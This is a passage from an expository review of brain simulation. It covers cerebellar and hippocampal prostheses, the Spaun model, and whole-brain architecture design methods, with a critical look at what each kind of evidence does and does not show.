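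A twin may also fail outside the conditions of its training. Wang's team tested new kinds of image, but always showed them on a screen to a mouse whose head was held still and who had no decisions to make. Their results don't show whether the twin would be accurate for a mouse that is hunting or expecting a reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have modelled only parts of the visual system during passive viewing, and they want to extend the method to natural behaviour. Lima's team took a step in that direction by training networks on freely moving mice.

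These twins also cannot learn as a mouse does. Training adjusts their weights to reduce prediction errors and is not meant to copy how a mouse's synapses change. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, although the recurrent stage still lets recent frames influence the response. If the mouse learns something that alters its neurons' responses, researchers have to record the neurons again and refit the twin.

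Defenders of these networks can reply that a coarse correspondence is enough for many purposes. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* uses a network trained on object recognition as a stand-in for the ventral stream. Researchers who use brain damage to judge what another area contributes to vision need to know how well the ventral stream could do alone on the same images. The network can provide an estimate without having a unit for every cell, because one of its layers closely fits recordings from IT, with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.88.

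This reply is convincing when the network is used to predict responses or to choose which images to show an animal, but it fails when the goal is to predict the effect of a drug or of silencing a cell. Bertram and colleagues similarly say that a network can predict accurately without being faithful to biology, but that its internal workings must be similar enough to the biology before anyone uses it to study mechanisms or interventions.

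The reply doesn't help someone who wants to copy a brain, and it helps an engineer less than it seems to. A network like Yamins's could recognise objects before anyone compared it with IT, so a good match adds nothing to what it can do. A twin is trained on recordings from a mouse's brain, but it learns to predict how the mouse's neurons respond. An engineer who wants the method the mouse's brain uses would still have to find it in the twin's features or through experiments on the twin.

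## Replacing living tissue with a model: the cerebellum and the hippocampus

A digital twin predicts how neurons will respond, but it sends nothing back to the brain. Some researchers have attached models to living brains. In the strictest version of this experiment, they remove or disable a piece of tissue, connect a model to the cells that sent the tissue input and the cells that received its output, and check whether the lost function returns.

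*Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* calls such a device a cortical prosthesis. A hearing implant or a robotic arm connects the brain to the outside world, so engineers know what one end of the device should receive or produce. A cortical prosthesis has brain signals at both ends, and it has to convert input to output as fast as the original tissue did, using noisy recordings from a few electrodes.

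*Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface* points out that a firing pattern that accompanies successful learning may not produce the memory, and that researchers have to impose or disrupt the pattern to find out. A replacement test does this, but it checks only the model's inputs and outputs, so success is evidence of a simulation in the narrow sense, not of an emulation.

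### How the cerebellum learns to blink

The cerebellum suits this test because it repeats one small circuit with little variation, and because biologists know which pathways carry its inputs and outputs. Around 1970, David Marr and James Albus proposed that the circuit learns by correcting errors. Masao Ito's group reported experimental support for the mechanism in 1982.

The standard example is eyeblink conditioning. An experimenter plays a tone and, a few hundred milliseconds later, blows a puff of air at the animal's eye. After many repetitions, the animal closes its eye before the puff arrives. Damage to the right part of the cerebellum permanently prevents this learning and abolishes blinks already learned. The theory explains the learning as follows:

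1. The tone excites cells in the pontine nuclei of the brainstem. Their axons, the mossy fibres, carry the signal to the cerebellum's granule cells.
2. Different granule cells fire at different moments during the tone, so the set of active cells marks how much time has passed. This idea is a later addition to the theory.
3. The granule cells' axons, called parallel fibres, excite the large Purkinje cells. Purkinje cells inhibit the deep cerebellar nuclei, which would otherwise trigger movement.
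4. The puff excites the inferior olive, another brainstem structure. Its climbing fibres carry an error signal to the same Purkinje cells, and parallel-fibre synapses that were active shortly before the error become weaker.
5. After many pairings, the tone no longer excites the Purkinje cells enough to keep them firing. They pause, and the deep nuclei drive the motor neurons that close the eyelid.
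6. The deep nuclei also inhibit the olive. Once the blink comes early enough, they block the error signal and the synapses stop weakening.

A simple form of the learning rule is:

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,x_i\,(c - c_0)$$

Here $w_i$ is the strength of the synapse from parallel fibre $i$, $x_i$ is that fibre's recent activity, $c$ is the firing rate of the climbing fibre, $c_0$ is its resting rate and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Climbing-fibre firing above the resting rate weakens the synapse, and firing below that rate strengthens it. If the experimenter keeps playing the tone without the puff, the synapses recover and the blink disappears.

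### A human-sized cerebellum that cannot learn

*Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) describes a model of this circuit at roughly the size of a human cerebellum. The model has 68 billion point neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, and it ran on all 82,944 nodes of the K computer, once Japan's leading supercomputer. It is made up of one-square-millimetre tiles, each with 819,200 granule cells and 1,024 Purkinje cells.

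Most connections in the cerebellum are short, so each tile exchanges spikes only with its neighbours. The time needed to simulate one second therefore stayed between 425 and 459 seconds as the number of nodes grew from 1,024 to 40,000. On the full machine, slower communication raised the time to 578 seconds. At that speed, simulating one minute of brain activity takes almost ten hours.

The team tested the model on the optokinetic response, a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. They fed a current that rose and fell regularly into the cells that carry visual motion signals. The Purkinje cells' firing rose and fell over a range similar to that recorded in rabbits, cats, monkeys and mice. The simulation included nothing beyond the output neurons, so it did not model the eye movement itself.

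It also had no plasticity, and the team left out the error signal that encodes how far the image has slipped across the retina. The largest cerebellar model therefore lacks both the changing synapses and the teaching signal that are central to the theory. Its Golgi cells, which inhibit granule cells, also fired unrealistically slowly at rest, at 0.1 Hz compared with 2 to 25 Hz in rodent recordings. As in Fudan University's human-scale model, the extra neurons add no biological data, because every tile is built by the same rules.

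A much smaller model has been more useful for studying learning. Gosui and Yamazaki (2016), in *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model*, ran just over 1 million neurons in real time on four GPUs and simulated five days of adaptation of the same reflex. The human-sized model would take almost eight years to simulate five days.

### An electronic cerebellum in a rat

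A device that replaces the blink circuit can be far simpler still. In *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System*, Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014) reduced the circuit to a short program with one number that changes through learning, and connected the program to a rat's brain.

An electrode array in the pontine nuclei picked up the rat's response to the tone. The program then started a trace $e(t)$, standing for Purkinje activity, that faded from its starting value. It ordered a blink when the trace, multiplied by the learned number $w$, fell below a threshold $\theta$:

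$$w\,e(t) < \theta$$

In the team's simulations, the trace fell from 1 to 0.5 over 350 milliseconds and $\theta$ was 0.2. If the trace fades in a straight line, which fits the timings they report, the blink command comes at:

$$t = 700\left(1 - \frac{0.2}{w}\right)\ \text{milliseconds after the program detects the tone}$$

At the starting value of $w = 0.5$, the trace ends before it reaches the threshold, so the rat does not blink. At 0.4 the rat blinks at the very end of the trace, and at 0.25 it blinks after 140 milliseconds. The program lowered $w$ when an electrode in the inferior olive detected a puff soon after a tone, and raised it when the electrode detected none. A third electrode, in the facial nucleus, produced the blink.

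The team anaesthetised the rat rather than removing its cerebellum. Anaesthesia stops a rat from learning or producing conditioned blinks, and this rat had never learned the task, so any such blink had to come from the device. The model therefore supplied a function that a drug had suspended, which is easier to arrange than repairing a damaged brain.

During the 190 pairings of tone and puff, the first response came on trial 29 and the first well-timed one on trial 118. Towards the end of training, well-timed blinks came regularly, on average 50 milliseconds before the puff. The team then played the tone alone 180 times. Well-timed blinks stopped after 30 of these trials, and the device triggered no blinks in the last 60.

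Electrical interference complicates this result. Each blink command left the olive electrode unable to detect signals for two seconds, so the experiment could not test how the deep nuclei inhibit the olive. In the program, this inhibition starts about 100 milliseconds after the blink command, and the delay matters because $w$ keeps falling until the command comes early enough to block the error signal. In the experiment, the delay had no effect because the electrode stopped detecting signals immediately. Herreros and colleagues accept that noise in the recordings probably helped to produce the well-timed blinks.

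The olive's resting activity also rose during training and fell afterwards. Under the learning rule, that drift alone would push $w$ in the direction the team hoped to see. To check, they simulated 20,000 sessions with the timing of the olive signals shuffled within each trial. The drift produced some blinks, but clearly fewer than the rat made. They then made the program recalibrate itself every 150 seconds, which removed the false learning in simulations using the rat's recordings.

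In *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis* (2015), Hogri, Bamford and colleagues put a similar model on a low-power chip and tested it in three anaesthetised rats. The puff came 300 milliseconds after the tone began.

| Rat | Puffs the chip detected | Trials with a blink, late in training | Average start of the blink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93% | 45% | 313 ms |
| 20 | 29% | 23% | 342 ms |
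| 21 | 43% | 50% | 169 ms |

All three rats learned, but in two of them the average blink began just after the puff, too late to protect the eye. The team expected blinks to start at about the time of the puff because the chip lacked the 100-millisecond delay. Recording quality also affected the results. For rat 15, the team took the puff signal from the trigeminal nucleus, an earlier stage where it was clearer. In rat 21, the chip often detected puffs that had not happened, which made blinks come early and caused some to continue after the puffs stopped.

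Hogri and colleagues make modest claims. Their chip has one adjustable synapse, where the animal may use hundreds of thousands or millions. The chip controls whether and when the animal blinks, but not how the eyelid moves. They write that the experiment does not prove that the cerebellum learns as their model does, and that the device still needs testing in awake animals with cerebellar damage.

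### Predicting one part of the hippocampus from another

Theodore Berger, Dong Song and colleagues at the University of Southern California (USC) took a different approach to the hippocampus by fitting equations to the relationship between two of its areas, CA3 and CA1, the second of which receives signals from the first. They did this without starting from a theory of how the hippocampus forms memories.

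Their multi-input, multi-output model predicts when each recorded CA1 neuron will fire from the earlier spikes of many CA3 neurons. In simplified form, it calculates a hidden voltage $u(t)$:

$$u(t) = k_0 + \sum_{n,\tau} k_n(\tau)\,x_n(t-\tau) + \sum_{n,\tau_1,\tau_2} q_n(\tau_1,\tau_2)\,x_n(t-\tau_1)\,x_n(t-\tau_2) + \sum_{\tau} h(\tau)\,y(t-\tau)$$

The value $x_n(t)$ is 1 if CA3 neuron $n$ fires at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $y$ records the CA1 neuron's own spikes in the same way. The constant $k_0$ sets a baseline. The function $k_n$ gives the effect of a single CA3 spike over time, $q_n$ gives the additional effect of two spikes from the same neuron, and $h$ gives the after-effects of the CA1 neuron's own firing. The model predicts a spike when $u(t)$ plus noise exceeds a threshold.

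A program fits these functions to recordings. They summarise everything that happens between the recorded cells, including the effects of unrecorded neurons, and no term has to correspond to an actual synapse. Hogri and colleagues call this a "black box" approach.

To use the model as a prosthesis, researchers turn its predicted CA1 spikes into electrical pulses. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, a computer detected patterns in a rat's CA3 and began stimulating CA1 within 50 milliseconds. Earlier rat work by Berger's group came closer to replacing living tissue. According to Herreros and colleagues, the system recorded the rats while they learned a task and, after their hippocampus was damaged, helped them recover what they had learned.

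### Memory trials in people

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested the method on people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. There were eight patients, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). Each saw a picture and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from four or five. The team fitted the model to one session of this task, then used it to stimulate CA1 in a later session while the patient looked at each new picture.

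Stimulation improved performance on the short-delay task by 37 percent over baseline. In a separate test, patients had to recognise pictures they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation during the original viewing improved their scores by 35 percent. These are relative gains, so a 35 percent improvement would raise a patient's score from 60 percent of the pictures recognised to 81 percent. Random stimulation did not help and sometimes made performance worse.

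In this trial, the patients' hippocampus stayed in place, and its CA3 neurons still sent their normal signals to CA1. The stimulation was added to those signals. Robert Hampson, who led the study, described it as a boost to memory and not a replacement. USC Viterbi's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) shows the model's predicted CA1 activity beside the recorded activity, which is more direct evidence about the model than the memory scores are.

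*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) covers 25 patients from the same pool. Some received stimulation from the CA3-to-CA1 model. Others received fixed patterns from a second model, which identifies the activity that accompanies pictures of animals, plants, tools or vehicles. The controls were random patterns or the pattern for a different kind of picture. The table combines results from both models and gives the percentage of delayed recognition trials that patients answered correctly.

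| Patients | Model-based stimulation | No stimulation | Control stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No head injury (11) | 81.1 | 70.6 | 71.9 |
| Repeated milder injuries (7) | 75.4 | 65.1 | 61.8 |
| Traumatic brain injury (7) | 80.5 | 70.6 | 60.2 |

Model-based stimulation improved memory performance by about ten percentage points over no stimulation in every group. In patients with traumatic brain injury, it beat control stimulation by 20 points, but about half of that gap arose because the control patterns made memory worse. The no-stimulation trials are therefore the better baseline.

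The paper concludes that patients with head injuries benefited more, but this is hard to see in these averages. Another reason for caution is that the team left out pictures of buildings, on which the fixed patterns had always reduced performance. The paper also says that 15 patients received fixed patterns, but its results table for that method lists 19.

A separate report on the fixed patterns, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024), was less encouraging. It covered 14 patients and five kinds of picture, this time including buildings. Among 67 combinations of patient and picture type, the matching pattern significantly improved recognition in nine and worsened it in five. Patterns meant for a different kind of picture improved it in seven and worsened it in nine. With all picture types combined, three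 patients did better with matching stimulation and four did worse.

Nearly all the gains from matching patterns came from patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. This could guide future trials, but each patient saw only about six or seven pictures per type with the matching pattern. The team estimates the study's statistical power at about 10 percent for each combination, so the study would miss most real effects and could not reliably distinguish one patient's response from chance.

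### Why better memory does not validate the model

The CA3-to-CA1 model calculates a new output from CA3's current activity, as a replacement for the tissue would have to. A fixed pattern is a sequence derived from recordings, which the computer plays whenever a certain kind of picture appears. This difference matters for interpreting the whole programme because if a fixed pattern improves memory, it does so without carrying out the calculation that the CA3-to-CA1 model is supposed to reproduce.

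Stimulating other parts of the brain can also improve memory. In a 2018 report for the medical news site MDedge, Remaly describes a project that did this by stimulating the temporal cortex, without trying to reproduce the output of CA1. The principal investigator said earlier work had shown that stimulation during periods of good function was likely to make memory worse. So timing alone can determine whether stimulation helps.

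The hardware is another difficulty, because it could only roughly reproduce even a perfect prediction of CA1's spikes. In the 2024 trial, the team could stimulate through at most 16 channels, each delivering no more than 20 pulses a second, and a pulse affects whatever cells lie near the electrode. In Physics World's *neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*, Brent Roeder, who led the trial, compared the method to a waiter who lifts a whole tray by supporting part of it. If he is right, the stimulation works because the patient's own hippocampus supplies the rest of the activity.

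However, model-based patterns did better than random ones in both the 2018 and the 2022 work, so the arrangement of the pulses probably matters. This supports the idea that the models capture something useful about hippocampal activity, but it does not show that they capture how CA3 drives CA1.

The evidence that the cerebellar devices replaced a function is stronger, because the anaesthetised rats could not produce conditioned blinks without them. Yet the devices did this with a single changing number. That simplicity is encouraging for engineers who want to borrow the cerebellum's method, which fits in a few lines of code and may apply to more than blinking. *Towards a Bio-Inspired Real-Time Neuromorphic Cerebellum* cites a cerebellar model that learned to balance a pendulum and a robot and to recognise handwritten digits. But the blinking result also shows that a very incomplete model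 can pass a test of one behaviour, which is a concern for anyone trying to copy a brain.

Hogri and colleagues compare the two kinds of prosthesis to two kinds of amnesia. A fitted hippocampal model can preserve responses the animal had already learned but cannot learn new ones, like a patient who forms no new memories. The cerebellar chip can learn but starts without what the animal had learned before, like a patient who has lost old memories. A full replacement would need to keep old learning and acquire new learning.

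Fitted models also need recordings from working tissue, which a patient with a damaged hippocampus may not have. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review from May 2026, describes memory prostheses as "still largely exploratory". *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, published that August, argues that progress will require engineers to design electrodes, chips and control systems together. USC Viterbi's *Turning Memory Loss into a Distant Memory* describes a plan to deliver memory stimulation through implants that some epilepsy patients already have for their seizures.

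Better implants would make the treatment more practical, but they wouldn't test the model itself. To do that, researchers could fit the CA3-to-CA1 model in a healthy animal, block the connection between the two areas, and test the animal on memories formed after the block. They could then replace the model's output with fixed patterns containing the same number of pulses. If the animal remembered just as well, the benefit would not depend on reproducing the signals CA3 sends to CA1.

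## Joining simulated regions into one working system

A model that replaces living tissue has to fit the brain around it, but when every region is a model, the models have to fit each other. This route aims more directly at general AI than copying or borrowing does, because people solve unfamiliar problems by combining abilities such as seeing, remembering and planning. But researchers usually model a region to answer questions about that region alone, and two such models rarely work together.

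The digital twin of mouse visual cortex can't be connected directly to the CA3-to-CA1 model of the hippocampus. The hippocampal model needs the time of every spike, which the twin's slow calcium signals don't provide. Those spikes must also come from the particular CA3 neurons that the model's builders recorded, and nothing in the twin corresponds to those neurons. An engineer could write a converter, but would have to invent a rule for what each spike means.

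Models that differ in detail are also hard to connect. A population-rate model outputs only an average, but a more detailed model connected to it needs as input which cells fired. The models may also have been built for different tasks. A network trained only to recognise digits can discard the slant of the handwriting, which a module that copies the digit needs.

In *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*, Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021) set out to model the hippocampus and its neighbouring regions as a program that infers hidden causes from observations. Ordinary programs of this kind cannot contain loops, but brain circuits often do. These programs also send signals backwards along their links during inference, whereas spikes travel along an axon in only one direction. The team therefore assigned each connection either to generating predictions or to inferring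 causes, and let loops close one time step later.

### Spaun's shared format

Spaun avoids most of these mismatches because one team built all its regions by the same method. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith et al., 2012) introduced it as a model of 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. It sees 28-by-28-pixel images through a single eye and answers by drawing with a simulated arm. According to Eliasmith's chapter *Building a Behaving Brain*, its neurons represent about 20 of the roughly 1,000 areas that anatomists identify. The modeled areas include visual, parietal, prefrontal and motor areas, the basal ganglia and the thalamus, but not the hippocampus or the cerebellum.

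The regions exchange vectors, or lists of numbers, which the team calls semantic pointers. A group of neurons represents a vector $x$ through its combined firing. The model's supplement, *A large-scale model of the functioning brain*, gives the rule for reading the vector out and the rule for connecting one group to the next:

$$\hat x = \sum_i a_i\,d_i, \qquad \omega_{ij} = \alpha_j\,(e_j\cdot d_i)$$

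Here $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and $d_i$ is its decoder, the contribution its firing makes to the estimate $\hat x$. Neuron $j$ in the next group fires most for vectors pointing in the direction $e_j$, and $\alpha_j$ is its sensitivity. The connection weight $\omega_{ij}$ follows from these values. To send the next group a function of $x$ instead of $x$ itself, a program solves for different decoders. A modeller can therefore specify what one region should send another and calculate the connection weights needed to send it.

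Spaun stores a list by binding each item to its position and adding up the results:

$$M = P_1 \otimes \text{FOUR} + P_2 \otimes \text{THREE} + P_3 \otimes \text{SIX}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for circular convolution, which combines two vectors into one of the same length. To recall the second item, the model reverses the binding with $P_2$ and gets THREE plus noise from the other items. Longer lists produce more noise, so Spaun makes more mistakes on them.

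### How the basal ganglia choose what happens next

An "action" in Spaun is often a change in the flow of information inside the model, such as sending what the eye sees to working memory. Each action has its own neurons in the striatum, the input stage of the basal ganglia. These neurons fire more strongly the better the action suits the current state of the cortex. Unless silenced, the output stage fires constantly and blocks every action. The striatal neurons for the best-suited action silence their part of the output stage, which releases that action while the others stay blocked.

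This circuit is older than Spaun. *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* (2021) traces it to the GPR model of the basal ganglia, which researchers had already tested in a mobile robot. *A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control* (2026) describes a controller by other designers that uses the same spiking basal ganglia model to coordinate arm movements with locomotion.

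To start the list task, an experimenter shows Spaun the characters "A3". The basal ganglia switch the model into a storage state, in which the visual areas compress each digit and the prefrontal cortex adds it to memory. When a question mark appears, the basal ganglia reroute the signals, and the model decodes the list one position at a time and sends each result to the arm. The other seven tasks use the same parts in different combinations, and nobody changes the model between tasks.

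| Task | What Spaun has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy drawing | Draw a digit in the style of the original | Sample drawings keep the style |
| Image recognition | Identify a handwritten digit | 94 percent correct |
| Reinforcement learning | Find which of three choices pays best | Choices match those of rats |
| Working memory | Repeat a list | 17 of 22 human averages fall within the model's 95 percent range |
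| Counting | Count up from one number by another | Takes as long per count as people do |
| Question answering | Say what is at a position, or where a digit is | Predicts most errors near the middle of the list |
| Rapid variable creation | Infer a rule from examples, such as 0074 → 74 | Completes new examples |
| Fluid reasoning | Complete a pattern, such as 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | 88 percent, after adjustment for comparison with people |

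Spaun's errors are better evidence that it works like the brain than its scores are, because a program could score well with a method quite unlike the brain's. Like people, Spaun remembers the first and last items of a list best, and its counting times vary more as it counts further. The team set the decay rate of working memory from human experiments outside the eight tasks and kept the model's parameters constant across tasks, which makes it less likely that they tuned the model to produce the human pattern.

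Two of the comparisons with people are looser. The paper puts human accuracy on digits at about 98 percent, but cites a study of a different digit collection. The fluid reasoning comparison uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test. Five of its 36 puzzles use only this kind of rule, and people average 89 percent on those five, but Spaun solved equivalent puzzles made of digits. Eliasmith reports that his laboratory later built a model on the same principles that takes the actual test and does about as well as an average person.

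### What the designers built in

Spaun's designers built in most of its abilities. Its visual system learned to compress images from photographs and handwritten digits, but the team defined the compression in working memory and the motor system by hand. They also built in the number line. The vector for TWO is the vector for ONE bound to a vector called AddOne, THREE is TWO bound to AddOne, and so on, so the model did not have to learn that three follows two.

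A program calculated the connection weights from the functions the designers wanted. According to the supplement, this optimisation "replaces learning" and isn't biologically plausible by itself, though a spike-based learning rule can produce the same networks.

While Spaun runs, its synapses change only in the reinforcement learning task. To infer a rule from examples, it averages the relation between successive items and holds the result in its neural activity. Eliasmith's team showed that learning which choice is rewarded most does not damage the other seven skills, which is useful because the system has shared parts. But Spaun cannot learn a completely new task, and its concepts are largely limited to the digits 0 to 9.

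Less of the model also consists of neurons than the list of regions suggests. It simulates only one of its four visual areas, IT, with spiking neurons. It uses ordinary calculations for the other three, V1, V2 and V4, because another 250,000 neurons would have made the model too large for the available hardware. Even without them, simulating one second took hours, according to SciTechDaily.

Flexible coordination is still an achievement, since no single part of Spaun could look at a list, remember it and write it down. Eliasmith contrasted this with AI systems of the time, most of which could do only one thing well. Language models now perform a far wider range of tasks without separate regions, so the contrast no longer favours Spaun. Leabra, another model that joins cortex and basal ganglia, uses the basal ganglia to control what enters prefrontal memory. *Frequently Asked Questions for: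 The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) compares such models to long short-term memory networks, an established kind of artificial network whose memory also has gates. Engineers therefore already have a version of this method.

### Later versions

Henry Markram of the Blue Brain Project said of Spaun, "It's not a brain model", because its neurons were so simple. Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016) responded with *BioSpaun*, which replaces some of those neurons with ones that have 20 compartments and nine types of ion channel. The detailed neurons ran in one simulation program and the rest of Spaun in another, with an interface passing signals between them. The team strengthened synapses in proportion to their distance along the dendrite so that each input would have about the same effect on the cell body.

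Digit recognition stayed at 94 percent with detailed neurons in IT, so a shared vector format can join regions modelled at different levels of detail. The result is weaker as an answer to Markram, because unchanged accuracy is no evidence that the task needed the extra detail.

The detailed neurons did allow a new kind of experiment, in which the team simulated the effects of tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels. Blocking half the channels in IT hardly affected recognition, but blocking 72 percent reduced it to chance. Blocking about 20 percent in a frontal area that keeps track of the current task made Spaun stop partway through counting or writing out a list. Eliasmith and colleagues called these results preliminary and had not checked them against living animals.

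*Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) enlarged the model to about 6.6 million neurons and 12 tasks. This version can process colour images and follow general instructions, which loosens the original model's limit of one fixed procedure per task. The Foresight Institute's talk summary *How to build a brain* describes a model with 6.3 million neurons and 20 billion connections that adapts when the mechanics of its arm change. In another talk, also titled *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith (2023) said he believed Spaun was still the world's largest functional brain model, meaning one that performs tasks.

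### Designing software from a map of the brain

One group with expertise in both neuroscience and programming built Spaun. Yamakawa doubts that any individual can design software for the whole brain this way, so his whole-brain architecture method divides the work. People who know neuroscience prepare a design, called the brain reference architecture, and programmers implement it without having to read the neuroscience papers.

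The design has two layers. The first is a map of information flow, which records groups of neurons and the bundles of axons between them. Its smallest unit is the uniform circuit, a group of neurons of one type in one place. Yamakawa assumes that each such group carries one kind of information, like a variable passed between two parts of a program. He considers a map of large regions such as "hippocampus" too coarse to reproduce what the brain does, and he considers modeling each cell's interior too demanding.

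The second layer is the hypothetical component diagram, which gives each circuit a job and each connection a meaning. Designers produce it in three steps:

1. They collect the anatomy of a region, choose an overall function that fits its inputs and outputs, and check that some set of components could perform it.
2. They list as many ways as they can of dividing that function among the region's circuits, using only connections on the map.
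3. They reject divisions that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

Yamakawa's example is learning from reward in the basal ganglia. A group of striatal cells called the matrix calculates the value of each possible action. Dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra calculate the prediction error, the difference between what the animal received and what it expected:

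$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The reward is $r$, $V(s)$ is the reward the animal expects from its current situation, and $V(s')$ is what it expects from the next one. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The error then changes the value $Q$ of the chosen action $a$ at a learning rate $\eta$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\delta$$

Suppose a rat expects 0.4 units of juice, presses the left lever, receives 1 unit, and the trial ends. The error is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of pressing left rises by 0.06, for example from 0.5 to 0.56. Once the rat fully expects the juice, the error is zero and the value stops changing. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

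The dopamine neurons' axons run to the striatum on the anatomical map, and the same link in the component diagram carries the error $\delta$. A programmer can calculate the values with a table or a neural network, without modeling dopamine receptors, but the component for the substantia nigra must send the error to the one for the striatum. A diagram that swapped the two components' jobs would fail the third step, because dopamine neurons respond to unexpected rewards much as $\delta$ does.

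### Merging modules and checking their fidelity

Several learning components can interact in ways their designers did not intend. Yamakawa recommends starting with simple rule-based stand-ins for all of them, then replacing the stand-ins with learning components one by one. If the system misbehaves after a replacement, the programmer knows which component to examine.

A harder problem is making modules built for one task useful for another. One team may build a model of the basal ganglia that chooses between levers, and another may build one that controls eye movements. Because both teams have labelled their components with circuits from the same map, they can tell which parts of the two programs overlap, which would be difficult with ordinary software. They can then merge each pair of shared components by keeping the one that is more faithful to the brain or by designing one that combines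 the strengths of both. The second option still requires somebody to invent the combined algorithm, because the labels only identify which parts to merge.

Yamakawa proposes four checks to keep the software from drifting away from the brain. The last column applies them to the lever example.

| Check | What it compares | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The software's layout with the anatomical map | Send the error from the dopamine component to the striatal one |
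| Function | Each component's behaviour with the job the diagram gives it | Raise the value of an action after a better reward than expected |
| Activity | A component's activity with that of recorded neurons | Respond in the dopamine component when neurons would, and stay quiet when they would |
| Performance | The whole program with the demands of the task | Learn to press the better lever |

The first two checks compare the program with the design, so a program can pass both and still be wrong about the brain if the design is wrong. Yamakawa therefore wants a separate review of whether the design agrees with neuroscience. He also suggests disabling part of the software and comparing the result with the effects of brain injury, which would test whether that part performs the right function.

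### What the projects have running

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative has published more designs than working systems. One early design identified part of the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, as the site where an animal tracks its position from its own movements. Taniguchi and colleagues extended this work to the hippocampus by matching its circuits to a robotics method that builds a map while tracking the robot's position in it. They ran no new simulations, but they argue that their design is feasible because the robotics method already works.

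Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025), in *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference*, gave jobs to the layers of the neocortex. In their design, the cortex estimates a changing state of the world, $s_t$, from observations $o_t$:

$$P(s_t \mid o_{1:t}) \propto P(o_t \mid s_t)\sum_{s_{t-1}} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\,P(s_{t-1} \mid o_{1:t-1})$$

Layer 4 supplies the sensory evidence, $P(o_t \mid s_t)$, which layer 2 then modulates. Layer 3 predicts how the state will change. One type of layer 5 cell turns that prediction into an expectation (the sum in the equation), and another type holds the updated estimate. Layer 6 selects the most probable state.

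For example, if the expectation gives an 80 percent chance that an object is moving left, and the new image is three times as likely if the object is moving right as if it is moving left, the estimate for "left" falls to about 57 percent. The dataset describes this division of labour but reports no program that carries it out and no score on any task, so the programmer's side of the method is still largely untested in these two projects.

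The Initiative has also begun to automate its reviews. *BRA Data Preparation Manual* (Yamakawa, 2022; revised October 2024) provides for a language model to assess whether a component's mechanism could perform its stated function. This could catch self-contradictory designs, but it is not evidence about what the neurons do.

The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, has a running system called Monty. Monty's modules imitate columns of neocortex, on the theory that the cortex repeats one basic circuit. Each module learns the shape of objects as a sensor moves over them, and the modules vote on which object is present. They all use one message format, which describes a feature, its location and its orientation, so a module for touch can exchange information with one for vision. This solves the problem of incompatible signals more simply than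 Yamakawa's method does, but it makes the modules alike. Monty mainly recognises objects and their orientation, a much narrower range of behaviour than Spaun's.

### Whether anatomy narrows the search

Yamakawa's main reason for following the brain is that anatomy could cut the number of designs to try. For example, ten modules have 90 possible one-way connections, which allow $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$, wiring patterns, and a complete map of the brain's connections would leave only one. But if each module could plausibly have any of five functions, there would still be $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, ways to assign them.

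The assigned functions are guesses, as the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative acknowledges. Its *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) says there is "little guarantee" that a component diagram describes the brain correctly, and advises designers to keep every candidate they cannot rule out, even if the candidates contradict one another. Yamauchi and colleagues list several rival theories of what the cortical layers compute, and say they selected connections to suit their chosen algorithm. Their diagram's fit with the anatomy is therefore weak evidence that the diagram is correct.

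Yamakawa says an advantage of his method is that it works in regions where recordings are hard to interpret, because anatomical data cover almost the whole brain. In those regions, however, the third step has the fewest findings to use for rejecting a wrong diagram. The anatomical map also combines species, with mostly human data for the neocortex and mostly rodent data for the structures beneath it.

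Guesses can still be useful if experimenters test them. For example, the cortical design predicts that one type of layer 5 cell should follow the updated estimate rather than the raw evidence. Recordings could disprove this. Engineers could separately test the benefit of anatomy by connecting the same modules once according to the map and once at random, training both systems equally, and comparing them on unfamiliar tasks.

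The brain's success is a reason to expect general intelligence from a simulated system only to the extent that the system's modules do the jobs that make the brain work. A system whose modules have the wrong functions might still work well.

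## Testing whether a simulation is right

A model can perform a task well without matching how the brain works, so researchers have to compare it with measurements from real tissue. Some of these comparisons rule out many more wrong models than others.

### Six kinds of test

The table runs roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Test | Wrong models it rules out | Wrong models that can still pass |
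|---|---|---|
| Plausible activity | Networks that fall silent or fire all at once | Almost any network that someone has tuned to fire at normal rates |
| Prediction of held-out data | Models that only memorised the data used to fit them | Models that learned correlations without the causes |
| Prediction under new stimuli | Models that work for only one kind of stimulus | Models with the right responses and the wrong internal workings |
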